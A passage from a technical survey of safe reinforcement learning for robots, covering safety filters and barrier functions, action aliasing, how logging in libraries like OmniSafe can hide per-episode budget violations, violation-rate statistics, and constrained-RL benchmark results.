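| The constraint captures the harm | A person stands at 9.8 m | The distance to the wall is still positive when the robot hits the person |

Motor limits are a common reason that no safe action exists. Ames and colleagues first present their filter for a machine that can apply any force, and treat real motors as an extension. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a geometric description of what to avoid doesn't ensure that the machine can avoid it. The starting point matters for the same reason, since a filter without an initial safe plan has nothing to fall back on. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*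 (2026) tests a robot whose backup plans end in a full stop, and proves safety at all later steps if the filter can accept the first request.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, a barrier function still keeps the machine inside a set, but a larger one than intended. On the sloping floor, for example, the robot stops about 5 cm over the line. An engineer who knows the largest possible disturbance can subtract its effect from the permitted movement, but the proof still covers only the kinds of error it accounts for. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) handles outside disturbances and one form of model error, and states that the guarantee generally excludes measurement noise, errors in how strongly the motors act, and the effects of acting in steps rather than continuously.

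Because a wrapper acts in steps, a robot that is safe at each check could still cross a limit between checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) prevents this with a stricter condition that accounts for the largest possible change before the next check.

Measurement noise can have a large effect on barrier filters that need speed or acceleration as well as position, as many filters for machines with inertia do. Suppose a controller reads a position sensor every 0.01 seconds, and the error alternates between +1 mm and −1 mm. The speed calculated from successive readings then jumps between −0.2 and +0.2 m/s, and the calculated acceleration reaches 40 m/s², eight times what the robot's brakes can deliver. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) proves that noise of this kind can push standard filters' commands to the motors' limits. Smoothing the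 measurements reduces the noise but adds delay.

Engineers can compensate for delay by applying the filter to the state the machine will be in when the command takes effect. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) predicts that state from the commands already on their way to the motors, and assumes that those commands keep the machine safe in the meantime. That assumption fails for the robot at 9.5 m, which will keep driving at 3 m/s for 0.2 seconds before any new command takes effect. The filter would have had to start slowing the robot earlier. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds that the prediction requires accurate knowledge of both the delay and the machine's dynamics. If the filter were set for a delay of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, its predicted position at 3 m/s would be 0.3 m short.

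Shields can also account for delayed observations. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the game so that the opponent may also withhold observations, up to an assumed worst-case delay, and tests the resulting shields on simulated cars that have to avoid pedestrians and other cars. The guarantee still depends on the real delay staying within that limit.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy?

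A filter also affects what the agent learns. The simplest way to train with one is to treat it as part of the environment. If the agent requests 3 m/s and the filter reduces this to 1 m/s, the learning algorithm uses only the request and the resulting reward. Alternatively, the programmer can make the filter the last layer of the policy network, so the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the request would change the final action.

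Both versions have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which the filter turns different requests into the same action. At 9.5 m, requests for 2 m/s and 3 m/s both become 1 m/s. The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward, so nothing in the data favours the more moderate request. If the filter is part of the environment, a network that has learned the value of each request perfectly will value 2 and 3 m/s equally. If the filter is part of the policy, lowering the request from 3 to 2.9 m/s leaves the final action at 1 m/s, so the calculated effect of the change is zero.

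Aliasing does less harm in the environment version, because the network's estimates always contain some error, which can still push the request in a useful direction. In the policy version, the zero gradient follows from the mathematics. If the robot has several controls, training can still adjust the sideways speed, because it loses only the part of the signal that points straight out of the safe set.

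The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w·‖requested action − safe action‖²

With w at 1, the penalty is 1 for requesting 2 m/s and 4 for requesting 3 m/s, so the agent has a reason to lower its request. The penalty also changes the task, since an agent may avoid useful actions near the limit to keep from being penalized.

In the policy version, researchers often add a similar term directly to the training loss. That term can move requests to the edge of the safe set but not inside it, and it does not account for an action's later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second network to predict all future penalties, an approach that can move requests into the interior of the set.

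They prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both versions. To find out which learns better, they ran experiments on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering past obstacles, and heating a building cheaply. With A2C, an algorithm whose policy picks actions at random from a learned distribution, the two versions made identical updates and gave identical results. With TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, the results differed:

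| TD3 training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No remedy for aliasing | The environment version did clearly better on three tasks, and the policy version slightly better on the pendulum |
| With remedies | The better of the two policy remedies matched or beat the environment version with a penalty on every task |
| Computing time | The policy version needed 3 to 12 times as much |

The penalty did not always help. With A2C it greatly improved results on the pendulum and the drone but slightly worsened them on the obstacle course, where the best route runs close to the limit. With the filter in the environment, a large w could also spoil training on the pendulum. The comparison shows the best of four values of w for each method, so an engineer who picks one value in advance may do worse.

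For most users, these results favour the environment version with a modest penalty, which adds little overhead and needs no change to the algorithm. They also show why a filter has to stay on after training. A policy that always had a filter may go on requesting 3 m/s at the wall because it never experienced a collision. Without the filter, it would hit the wall within 0.2 seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise note that when a shield corrects actions after the agent chooses them, the finished policy may still make unsafe requests, even if each one was penalised in training.

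Adding a filter only after training also causes problems, because the corrected actions can take the policy into situations that did not occur during training. Ju and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to train with the filter in place.

### Do filters make agents timid?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make an agent too cautious to do its task well, despite common complaints that it does. The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which starts from the largest set of states in which the machine can avoid failure forever and changes an action only if it could take the machine out of that set.

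The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, every episode starts inside this set, rewards are bounded, and the environment's behaviour does not change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. The best policy for the filtered environment, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The theorem does not bound how long learning takes, so action aliasing can still slow an agent down.

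Oh and colleagues tested the idea with Safety-Gymnasium's two-wheeled Car robot. In one task it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square boundary, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside the boundary. The pillars and boundary stayed in place between episodes. They could not compute a perfect filter, because the exact method handles at most about six continuous state variables and the benchmark has more than 40 observations. They used two approximations instead:

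- One filter used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method.
- The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the robot could then reach a safe state, such as a full stop. It recorded no violations in five training runs on each task.

Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as an agent whose episodes were simply ended after a violation. With the simulating filter, the agent also learned to circle much faster, probably because the filter removed unproductive crashes. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only the average cost, had the most violations of any method on the goal task.

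The experiment ran only in simulation, so it did not test the filter on a machine that differs from the model it relies on. The Car robot is also an easy case for a filter because it can simply stop, unlike a drone or a walking robot.

Practical filters can be very conservative. Kim and colleagues compared three filters that use the same backup policy in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway passes through repeatedly, and the robot can avoid it only by moving into a side pocket. The table gives averages over five trials.

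| Filter | When it lets the policy act | Steps with the policy's action unchanged | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | When the action keeps the robot where the backup would work immediately | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | When the backup would still work one step later | 55.3% | No |
| Gatekeeper | When the backup would work at some later moment, up to 10 seconds ahead | 87.5% | Yes |

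Backup CBF and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never finished. Gatekeeper also considered whether the robot could safely continue to the goal region, which counts as a refuge too. On a simulated highway, all three filters completed the task, but only gatekeeper did so without overriding the policy. The other two caused unnecessary lane changes because they checked whether the backup manoeuvre was safe, not whether the policy's own route was.

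These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees full performance only with the most permissive filter, and the 20% rule is much more restrictive than that. The policy's 3 m/s command would have taken the robot to 9.8 m after one step, still short of the wall, and for a robot that can stop at once, a perfect filter would have allowed anything up to 5 m/s. But a filter with no margin depends completely on the assumptions in the table. It would let the robot stand right next to the wall, where a sensor error of 1 cm is enough for a collision. Some of the apparent overcaution is the allowance for errors that a physical machine needs, and Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

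### What filter software leaves to the user

Software can do much of the calculation in a filter, but an engineer still has to describe the machine and the harm to prevent. The tools below include research code published with the papers.

| Task | Software | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a shield | Tempest | Formal safety rules and a model of what the environment can do |
| Filtering with a known model | *safe-control-gym* | Limits on states and motor commands, and equations of motion for any machine other than its cart and drones |
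| Switching to a backup | Code from Kim and colleagues | A backup policy, a model and a set of states that are safe indefinitely |
| Learning a filter by reachability | Code from Oh and colleagues | A definition of failure, a simulator and, for the simulating filter, a known safe state |
| Projecting actions inside a policy network | cvxpylayers | A convex description of the safe actions |

Tempest (Pranger and colleagues, 2021) builds shields for environments with random behaviour. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites it among earlier tools. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the policy version's long computing times to cvxpylayers, the general package they used to put optimisation problems inside neural networks. Neither tool can check whether the user's model matches the machine.

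Aerospace engineers often call this kind of protection run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the term for safety filtering in complex control systems. The term covers the monitor, main controller and backup together, so a package of this kind also needs a backup controller that suits the particular aircraft.

Reachability tools come closest to finding the safe set automatically. They work backwards from the failure states to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The exact calculation covers the state space with a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. A drone that moves freely in three dimensions has 12 variables, for its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes building filters for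 high-dimensional systems as computationally challenging in general. Engineers therefore simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate the answer, both of which weaken the guarantee.

A filter can also be too slow for the machine it runs on. In the hallway test, the original version of gatekeeper needed about 11 milliseconds per decision, and a version that checked all the switching times in parallel needed 1.3. Both fit easily within that robot's 100-millisecond control interval, but a controller that acts 500 times a second has only 2 milliseconds per decision, which is too short for the original version.

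### Why a filter does not enforce a budget

A per-step filter does not keep a running total. The filter at the wall makes the same decision whether the robot has spent 0 or 500 steps of the episode in hazard circles. If its constraint covers only the wall, the robot can exceed a budget of 25 without the filter ever intervening.

A filter could instead prevent all cost by keeping the robot out of every hazard. If its assumptions held, the robot would meet any budget, both on average and in every episode. Oh and colleagues describe their problem as the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero. A zero budget is appropriate when the cost is a collision with a person, but it is too strict for less serious costs. For example, a robot with a budget of 25 may need to cross the edge of a hazard to reach its goal, and the filter would always block it.

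An engineer can turn a budget into a per-step limit by adding the remaining budget z to the state, as Sauté RL does, and requiring z ≥ 0 at every step. The filter must then account for the cost the robot will still incur before it can get clear of the hazard. For example, a robot in the middle of a hazard circle with one unit of budget left and five steps to the edge has no safe action, although z is still positive. SOOPER's hand-over rule includes an estimate of this future cost, but its guarantee covers only the average cost.

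The 20% rule could also provide a margin here. If h is the unspent budget z and each step in a hazard costs 1, the rule permits another unit of cost while z is 5 or more and forbids it at 4. The remaining 4 units are enough for a robot that can always leave the hazard within four steps, but not for the robot in the middle of the circle.

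## What do the tools log, and what can the logs show?

An engineer needs the software's logs to tell whether a budget or a filter held during a run. By default, OmniSafe and SafePO log the average cost over many episodes, not the cost of each episode. Logs for a filter need to record how often it intervened, because a count of violations doesn't show this.

### The fields in each log

When an episode ends, OmniSafe (2023) logs the total cost (`Metrics/EpCost`), the total reward (`Metrics/EpRet`) and the number of steps (`Metrics/EpLen`). Once per epoch (one batch of experience and the policy update that follows it), the logger writes a row of averages to `progress.csv`. `PPOLag` also logs the Lagrange multiplier (`Metrics/LagrangeMultiplier`).

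OmniSafe's logger can also store the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of a field. `PPOLag` enables these statistics for the multiplier, which takes only one value per epoch, but the base code does not enable them for episode cost. In an example from the logger's documentation, the mean episode cost is 23.93 and the maximum is 25.48. With a budget of 25, the mean would be within the limit even though at least one episode exceeded it.

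SafePO's *Logger* describes a similar file with the fields `EpRet` and `EpCost`. The spread and extremes are again off by default, and a user has to request them at the start because the logger rejects any field missing from the first row. The statistics class in the newer MASA library always keeps the standard deviation, minimum and maximum alongside the mean.

The environments mostly leave recording to the user. Safety-Gymnasium returns a cost at every step and stores nothing. Yuan and colleagues describe *safe-control-gym* as returning the value of every constraint in the `info` dictionary at each step. Unlike a count of violations, these values show how close a system is to its limits. For example, a drone at −0.01 is within its limit but much closer to it than a drone at −0.30.

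*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents a filter package for simulated drones with built-in record-keeping. For each action, the filter returns the corrected action, a diagnostic flag and the value of each barrier function.

| Tool | What it records or returns | Who has to save it |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | Averages of `EpCost`, `EpRet` and `EpLen`, and the multiplier where there is one | The library, once per epoch |
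| SafePO | `EpCost` and `EpRet`, with spread and extremes on request | The library, once per epoch |
| Safety-Gymnasium | `cost`, `terminated` and `truncated` at each step | The user |
| *safe-control-gym* | The value of each constraint at each step | The user |
| SafeRL-Lite | Violations, with time and severity | The library, per episode |
| ParallelCBF | Corrected action, flag and barrier values at each step | The user, apart from a buffer of recent training metrics that the package saves if a run halts |

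OmniSafe can create a separate evaluation environment for tasks that need one, but its standard on-policy log has no field for evaluation cost. The log's `EpCost` therefore comes from training episodes.

### Which episodes the average covers

OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms* defines `EpCost` as the average cost of the epoch, but the OmniSafe source code averages the last 50 episodes. With 20 episodes per epoch, that average covers two and a half epochs and three different policies. If the average cost rises to 30 after several epochs at 20, the log shows 24, because only 20 of the 50 episodes come from the new policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists a `window_lens` setting that changes the number of episodes averaged.

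`PPOLag` also uses this average to update the multiplier. In the example, the multiplier would fall because 24 is under the budget, even though the latest policy is over it. The window therefore adds to the delay that makes Lagrangian methods overshoot. SafePO instead updates its multiplier from the current episodes, according to its *Lagrangian Methods*.

Running several processes at once makes the logged average span even more policies. With four processes, each collects 5,000 of the 20,000 steps in an epoch, or five episodes, and keeps its own window of 50 episodes. The average then covers 200 episodes from ten successive policies.

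When an epoch ends in the middle of an episode, OmniSafe prints a warning and trains on the episode's steps, but leaves their cost out of `EpCost`. With 16 parallel copies of the environment, each copy runs for 1,250 steps per epoch, which is one full episode of 1,000 steps and 250 steps of another. A fifth of the steps used for training are then missing from the logged cost. If episodes vary in length, short ones are more likely to finish before the epoch ends, so the average gives them too much weight.

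OmniSafe also saves a policy that is newer than the costs logged in the same epoch. In each epoch, it runs the policy, updates it, writes the log row and then saves the network, so none of the logged episodes used the saved policy. The last update is usually small, but even a small update can change the cost considerably.

### Settings that change what a cost means

Papers usually define the constraint on discounted cost, while logs report the undiscounted sum. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, set a limit on the expected discounted total but report the number of violating steps per episode. During training, OmniSafe uses discounted estimates to determine which actions an update discourages and the undiscounted `EpCost` to determine how strongly.

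Discounted and undiscounted costs can differ greatly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends a steady 2.5% of its time in hazards has an undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000 steps but a discounted cost of about 2.5. A discounted budget of 25 would let the robot spend a quarter of its time in hazards, for an undiscounted cost of 250. Hazards late in an episode add almost nothing to the episode's discounted cost, but they still influence the policy because the algorithm estimates future cost starting from each state the robot visits.

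OmniSafe logs both discounted and undiscounted costs. Its `Value/cost` field is the average discounted future cost that the cost network predicts. For the robot above, it would be around 2.5 when `EpCost` is 25, so a reader who compared `Value/cost` with the budget would underestimate the robot's cost by a factor of ten.

Scaling can cause a similar mistake. Some users rescale costs to make training more stable. OmniSafe then stores the original cost separately and logs it, but a user's own script might add up the rescaled costs instead. If the scaling divides every cost by ten, the script reports 25 for an episode with a total cost of 250.

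Total cost also depends on how long an episode lasts. A walking robot that falls after 200 steps with a cost of 10 is well under a budget of 25, but it spent 5% of its steps in hazards, twice the rate that the budget allows over 1,000 steps. Dividing `EpCost` by `EpLen` gives this rate. Safety-Gymnasium returns separate flags for episodes that end by themselves (`terminated`) and episodes that a time limit cuts off (`truncated`), but OmniSafe's standard log does not distinguish them, so a low `EpLen` is the main sign of early endings. A low `EpLen` would also help to identify the early-terminated agents with a cost of exactly 25.00.

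During training, OmniSafe's on-policy algorithms draw each action at random from a distribution around the network's preferred action. An evaluation can keep this noise or always take the preferred action, and the two can give very different costs. For example, a policy that averages 25 with the noise, because its episodes cost either 0 or 50, may cost 0 in every episode or 50 in every episode without it. An engineer who plans to switch the noise off on the robot should evaluate the policy without it.

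### What an average can exclude

Even a perfectly measured average leaves a lot of room. Markov's inequality states that for any cost X that is never negative,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a

If the average cost per episode is 24, at most 24% of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. A policy would reach that limit with a cost of 100 in 24 of every 100 episodes and zero in the other 76.

The inequality excludes very little for costs just above the budget of 25. With an average cost of 24, it allows up to 92% of episodes (24/26) to cost 26 or more. For example, if twelve episodes cost 26 each and a thirteenth costs 0, the average is exactly 24, but twelve of the thirteen exceed the budget.

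Adding the standard deviation s to the average m makes it possible to work out a minimum for the worst episode. For a given average, costs vary most when every episode costs either nothing or the maximum M. The variance s² is then m(M − m), so in general

M ≥ m + s²/m

OmniSafe's benchmark lists an average cost of 21.72 with a standard deviation of 32.06 for `PPOLag` on the easier constrained task in which a Car robot has to reach a goal. The highest of the ten evaluation results must have been at least 69 by the formula, or about 64 if the developers used the sample standard deviation. Either figure is more than two and a half times the budget of 25, although the average was within it.

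The bound doesn't show how many episodes exceeded it. To count them, an engineer needs the cost of each episode. At eight bytes per episode, a million episodes take only eight megabytes of storage.

### What a few trials can exclude

If trials are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate when n trials produce no violations.

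| Trials, none with a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 trials, the limit is close to 3/n. On a robot that acts 60 times a second, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 14 hours of continuous driving, not counting resets. Even a 1% violation rate is high for a machine in regular use, because at 100 episodes a day it means a 63% chance of at least one violation per day.

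The formula requires independent trials. Ten drives on one afternoon share the same battery, floor and camera calibration, so they are weak evidence about a different day. Rows in a log of moving averages are not independent either. With 20 new episodes per epoch and a window of 50, each row shares 30 episodes with the one before, so three consecutive averages under 25 are weaker evidence than three separate tests.

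The number of trials also depends on the question. Oh and colleagues' simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The many episodes in those runs are good evidence about those five agents. For predicting what would happen with a sixth agent, however, the sample is five runs, and up to 45% of new runs could include a violation.

Ma and colleagues underestimate this kind of uncertainty in their records. From a trial run of 1,000 attempts at collecting demonstrations, they predicted a 40% success rate in scenes with several obstacles. In the full campaign, 44.6% of 13,000 such attempts succeeded. They put the gap at more than ten standard deviations and conclude that small trial runs systematically underestimate success in harder scenes. But their calculation leaves out chance variation in the trial run. If that run used the same mix of scenes, about 260 of its attempts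 had several obstacles, which gives its estimate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gap is then about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

### What a filter should record

A count of violations is even harder to interpret when a filter can change actions. For the robot that approaches a wall under the 20% rule, starting 0.5 m away and acting every 0.1 seconds, an invented record of three steps might read:

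| Step | Proposed speed | Speed sent | Reason | Solver | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 3.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | Wall | Solved | 2 ms |
| 211 | 3.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | Wall | Solved | 2 ms |
| 212 | 3.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | No answer, last command repeated | Timed out | 100 ms |

The robot is still 24 cm from the wall after these steps, so the violation count is zero. It would also be zero if the policy had proposed safe speeds. The proposed speeds show that this policy has not learned to slow down.

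The filter failed at step 212 because the solver didn't finish within the control interval. The robot kept its old speed, although the correct limit was 0.64 m/s. The guarantee did not cover that step, and only the solver and time columns show this. An average computing time would hide the problem, since 997 steps at 2 ms and three at 100 ms average about 2.3 ms. The log should therefore record the longest computing time and the number of missed deadlines.

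Without a record of why the filter changed each action, an engineer could not tell whether the policy keeps driving at walls and needs more training, or a faulty sensor is making the filter detect walls everywhere and needs repair. The executed action matters too, because a learning algorithm that has to predict how the machine responds needs the action that actually moved it. This can differ from the filter's output, for example because of command noise, which *safe-control-gym* can simulate.

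Suppose two policies each finish 1,000 steps without a violation, but the safety filter intervenes twice for the first and 400 times for the second. The first result is some evidence that the policy avoids danger. The second mainly reflects the filter's behavior, so it is evidence of the machine's safety only while the filter is running and its model is right. A low intervention count can also be misleading, because a filter doesn't intervene when its sensor misses an obstacle.

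The number of interventions depends on whether the log counts steps or encounters. A robot that spends one second slowing down at a wall may produce ten interventions by the first method and one by the second. Lowering a request from 1.01 to 1.00 m/s also counts as much as lowering it from 3 to 1 m/s, so it is useful to log the size of each change. "Violation" can be ambiguous too. SafeRL-Lite's agent logs unsafe actions and updates a violation counter, but its wrapper may replace those actions before they take effect. A count of unsafe requests would then differ from a count of speeds above the limit for the same episode.

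ParallelCBF covers part of this list. The filter receives the proposed action as an input, so the calling program can save it next to the corrected one, and the barrier values show which limit was close. Ma and colleagues do not list computing time among the contents of the filter's result. With one obstacle, the filter uses a formula, so there is no solver that could fail, but the planned version for several obstacles uses one. CommonPower, another library with a safety shield, logs shield information at the end of each training episode, which is too coarse to locate a failure like the one at step 212.

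Ma and colleagues also try to prevent people from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results. Their package writes the pass criteria to a file before training and returns a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In their demonstration, a trained policy failed its criterion, and the software stopped the next training stage and saved the recent metrics. This is only one case, and the package's first release has only a two-dimensional toy environment. The hash can reveal a change only if someone keeps the original hash, since anyone can write a new file with easier criteria and compute a new one.

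### Reading an invented log

The rows below are an invented example of the end of a `PPOLag` run with 20 episodes per epoch, a budget of 25, a window of 50 episodes and a multiplier that changes by 0.01 for each unit of excess cost.

| `Train/Epoch` | `Metrics/EpCost` | `Metrics/EpLen` | `Metrics/LagrangeMultiplier` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 497 | 21.2 | 1000 | 0.46 |
| 498 | 19.6 | 1000 | 0.41 |
| 499 | 23.6 | 1000 | 0.39 |

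All three averages are under 25. The episodes ran to their full length, so the low costs don't come from episodes ending early. The multiplier is falling, as it should for a policy within its cost limit.

Suppose the engineer had also saved the cost of every episode. Sorted by size, the 20 costs from epoch 499 are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 62, 71, 84, 95, 108, 120

They add up to 600 and average 30. The logged average is 23.6 because its window also includes the 20 episodes of epoch 498, which averaged 20, and the last ten of epoch 497, which averaged 18.

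This policy may or may not meet a budget of 25 on expected cost. Its costs vary so much between episodes that the mean of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9, and the true mean could be below 25. The policy clearly breaks a per-episode budget of 25, since six of the 20 episodes exceeded it and the worst reached nearly five times the limit. The 95% confidence interval for the share of episodes over budget is 12% to 54%.

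The typical episode is harmless, with a median cost of 7, so an engineer who watched two or three episodes could easily miss the problem. The maximum cost alone would have revealed it. `PPOLag` lowered the multiplier in the final epoch because it used the average of 23.6, whereas using only the latest 20 episodes would have raised it by 0.05. The policy saved at the end of the run comes from that last update, which applied a weaker penalty on cost, and none of the logged episodes used that policy.

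## Do trained policies keep their budgets in simulation?

In a simulator, researchers can train the same algorithm many times and average out the noise that makes a single log hard to read. Tomilin and colleagues did this on a large scale with their CRAX benchmark, which has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 cases. In three tasks, the Point robot reaches goals, drives in circles or pushes a block. In the other five, a humanoid moves under a speed limit or a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps around hazard zones, a six-legged spider robot walks with some feet off the ground, and a two-joint arm reaches for targets among hazards.

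Eight algorithms were trained on every case for 500 million steps. All except plain PPO take cost into account. Each combination ran ten times with different random seeds. The safety test was an average cost below 25 over 128 evaluation episodes. However, an appendix to the paper describes the reported costs as coming from training episodes, which would include exploration noise.

| Algorithm | Cases with average cost below 25 | Cases won on reward | Cases with average cost below 27 | Highest average cost |
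|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 23 of 24 (96%) | 2 | 24 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 6 | 23 | 32.5 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 19 (79%) | 1 | 24 | 26.5 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 8 | 21 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 3 | 21 | 36.3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 1 | 12 | 418 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 (25%) | 1 | 6 | 481 |
| PPO, no constraint | 3 (12%) | 2 | 3 | 1,245 |

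An algorithm wins a case if it earns the most reward of all those below the limit of 25. The column for a limit of 27 shows how much the safety percentages depend on small differences. The PID multiplier missed the budget in five cases, but never by more than 1.5, so it would have passed all 24 with the looser limit. The looser limit would not help Sauté, the fixed penalty or plain PPO, because they missed by at least eight units each time.

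A multiplier should produce average costs close to the budget of 25, since it leaves no margin. CRPO often just misses the budget for a similar reason. Tomilin and colleagues gave it no tolerance around the budget, so it went back to increasing reward as soon as its estimated cost fell to the limit. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO with a multiplier had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPO won because it stayed within the budget, although a cost difference of 0.2 per episode would hardly matter on a robot.

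### What the safest algorithm gave up

PPO with a multiplier has the best safety record but came first in only two cases, both at the easiest level. On the hardest block-pushing task, it earned a reward of 5.8 at a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 at a cost of 24.3, so a much better policy was possible within the same budget.

A policy can also meet a budget by doing almost nothing. At the hardest level, the spider has to keep four of its six feet off the ground. Five algorithms had average costs below 2 on this task and count as safe, but their rewards were only 0.0 or 0.1. The other three earned rewards between 15 and 18, with costs above 100. Nine of FOCOPS's 20 successes came on the spider, the walker and the humanoid with a speed limit, where it earned less than a fifth of the best reward within budget.

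In three cases even plain PPO stayed below 25. Meeting the budget there is no evidence that an algorithm can control cost.

### Over budget on the way to a safe policy

For four algorithms at the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the budget, averaged over all of training. They counted the excess as zero whenever the policy was within budget and divided the average by 25, so a value of 1 means an average excess of 25.

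P3O learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest excess on every task except driving in circles, with a value above 1 on the humanoid's speed-limit task. The PID multiplier had a smaller excess than the ordinary multiplier wherever either went over budget, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for it.

All four algorithms finished the speed-limit task within budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and FOCOPS barely learned to move. A table of final costs leaves out the earlier violations, which would matter on a real machine.

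### Seeds, settings and camera images

Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level to find out how many runs a fair comparison needs. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each final score and averaged the half-widths over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost. The average half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds.

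If a policy's average cost is 24, a half-width of 22% gives a range of about 19 to 29 for the true value. On the easiest tasks, ten seeds reduce the half-width to about 5%, which narrows the range to 22.8 to 25.2. That is still too wide to distinguish a cost of 24.9 from one of 25.1.

A few runs can also agree by chance. On the arm and block-pushing tasks, the first three runs gave similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. An average over so few runs can be far off. On the easiest arm task, Sauté earned an average of 177 over the ten seeds of the main experiment, but only 25 over three seeds of a tuning experiment that lists the same settings.

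Reward also depended heavily on settings unrelated to safety. PPO's clip setting limits how much one update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward on the easiest block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81 for the two multiplier methods and P3O. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, earned about 50. The main comparison used 0.3, so some of FOCOPS's lead on this task came from a clip setting that lowered the other three methods' rewards.

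Cost was much less sensitive to the settings than reward was. On the goal and block-pushing tasks, the multiplier methods and FOCOPS nearly always stayed within two units of the budget. For these algorithms, a cost close to the budget is therefore a more repeatable result than a high reward.

Sauté was the exception. Tomilin and colleagues set the discount factor in its budget update to 0.99, whereas Sootla and colleagues used 1. With a factor below 1, the budget grows back while the agent avoids hazards, so over a long episode the agent can exceed the undiscounted cost limit. At 0.95, average costs on three tasks were between 84 and 102. At 0.999 they were below 12, but the reward was negative on both Point robot tasks. Sauté's 25% is therefore weak evidence against the method as Sootla and colleagues used it. Still, none of the tested settings both kept the Point robot within budget and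 earned a useful reward.

In all of these experiments, the policies received measurements such as joint positions and distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four algorithms on small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four, including plain PPO, learned anything useful. On the Point robot's three tasks, they earned less reward than with measurements and met the budget less reliably, especially when the camera was outside the robot. Robots that rely on cameras therefore shouldn't be expected to match the percentages in the table.

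### When the budget is zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested a stricter requirement, that whole episodes pass without any cost. They trained ten existing algorithms, as implemented in SafePO, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the budget set to zero, and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO. Each SB-TRPO update aims for at least 75% of the largest cost reduction possible with a step of that size, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Each algorithm ran with five seeds for 20 million steps, and the results cover the last 50 training episodes of each run.

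The table shows eight of the algorithms on a harder version of the Point robot's goal task.

| Algorithm | Episodes with no cost | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 81% | −2.3 | 17 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.1 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| P3O | 64% | 0.1 | 36 |
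| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |

The first five algorithms would all count as safe under an average budget of 25, but CPO and SB-TRPO had episodes with costs well above 25. All of CPO's cost came from 14% of its episodes, which must have averaged about 66 each. The 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes with any cost averaged about 56.

On each of the four goal and pushing tasks, the algorithm with the most cost-free episodes (between 84% and 93%) failed at the task, with a negative average reward. Videos of a circling task show how this happens. Robots trained with CPO mostly moved back and forth near the centre, where they were unlikely to cross the boundary but got little reward. Robots trained with SB-TRPO circled properly and had no cost in 99% of episodes.

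With a zero budget, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because the measured cost is never below zero. If the multiplier starts low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays too cautious for the rest of training.

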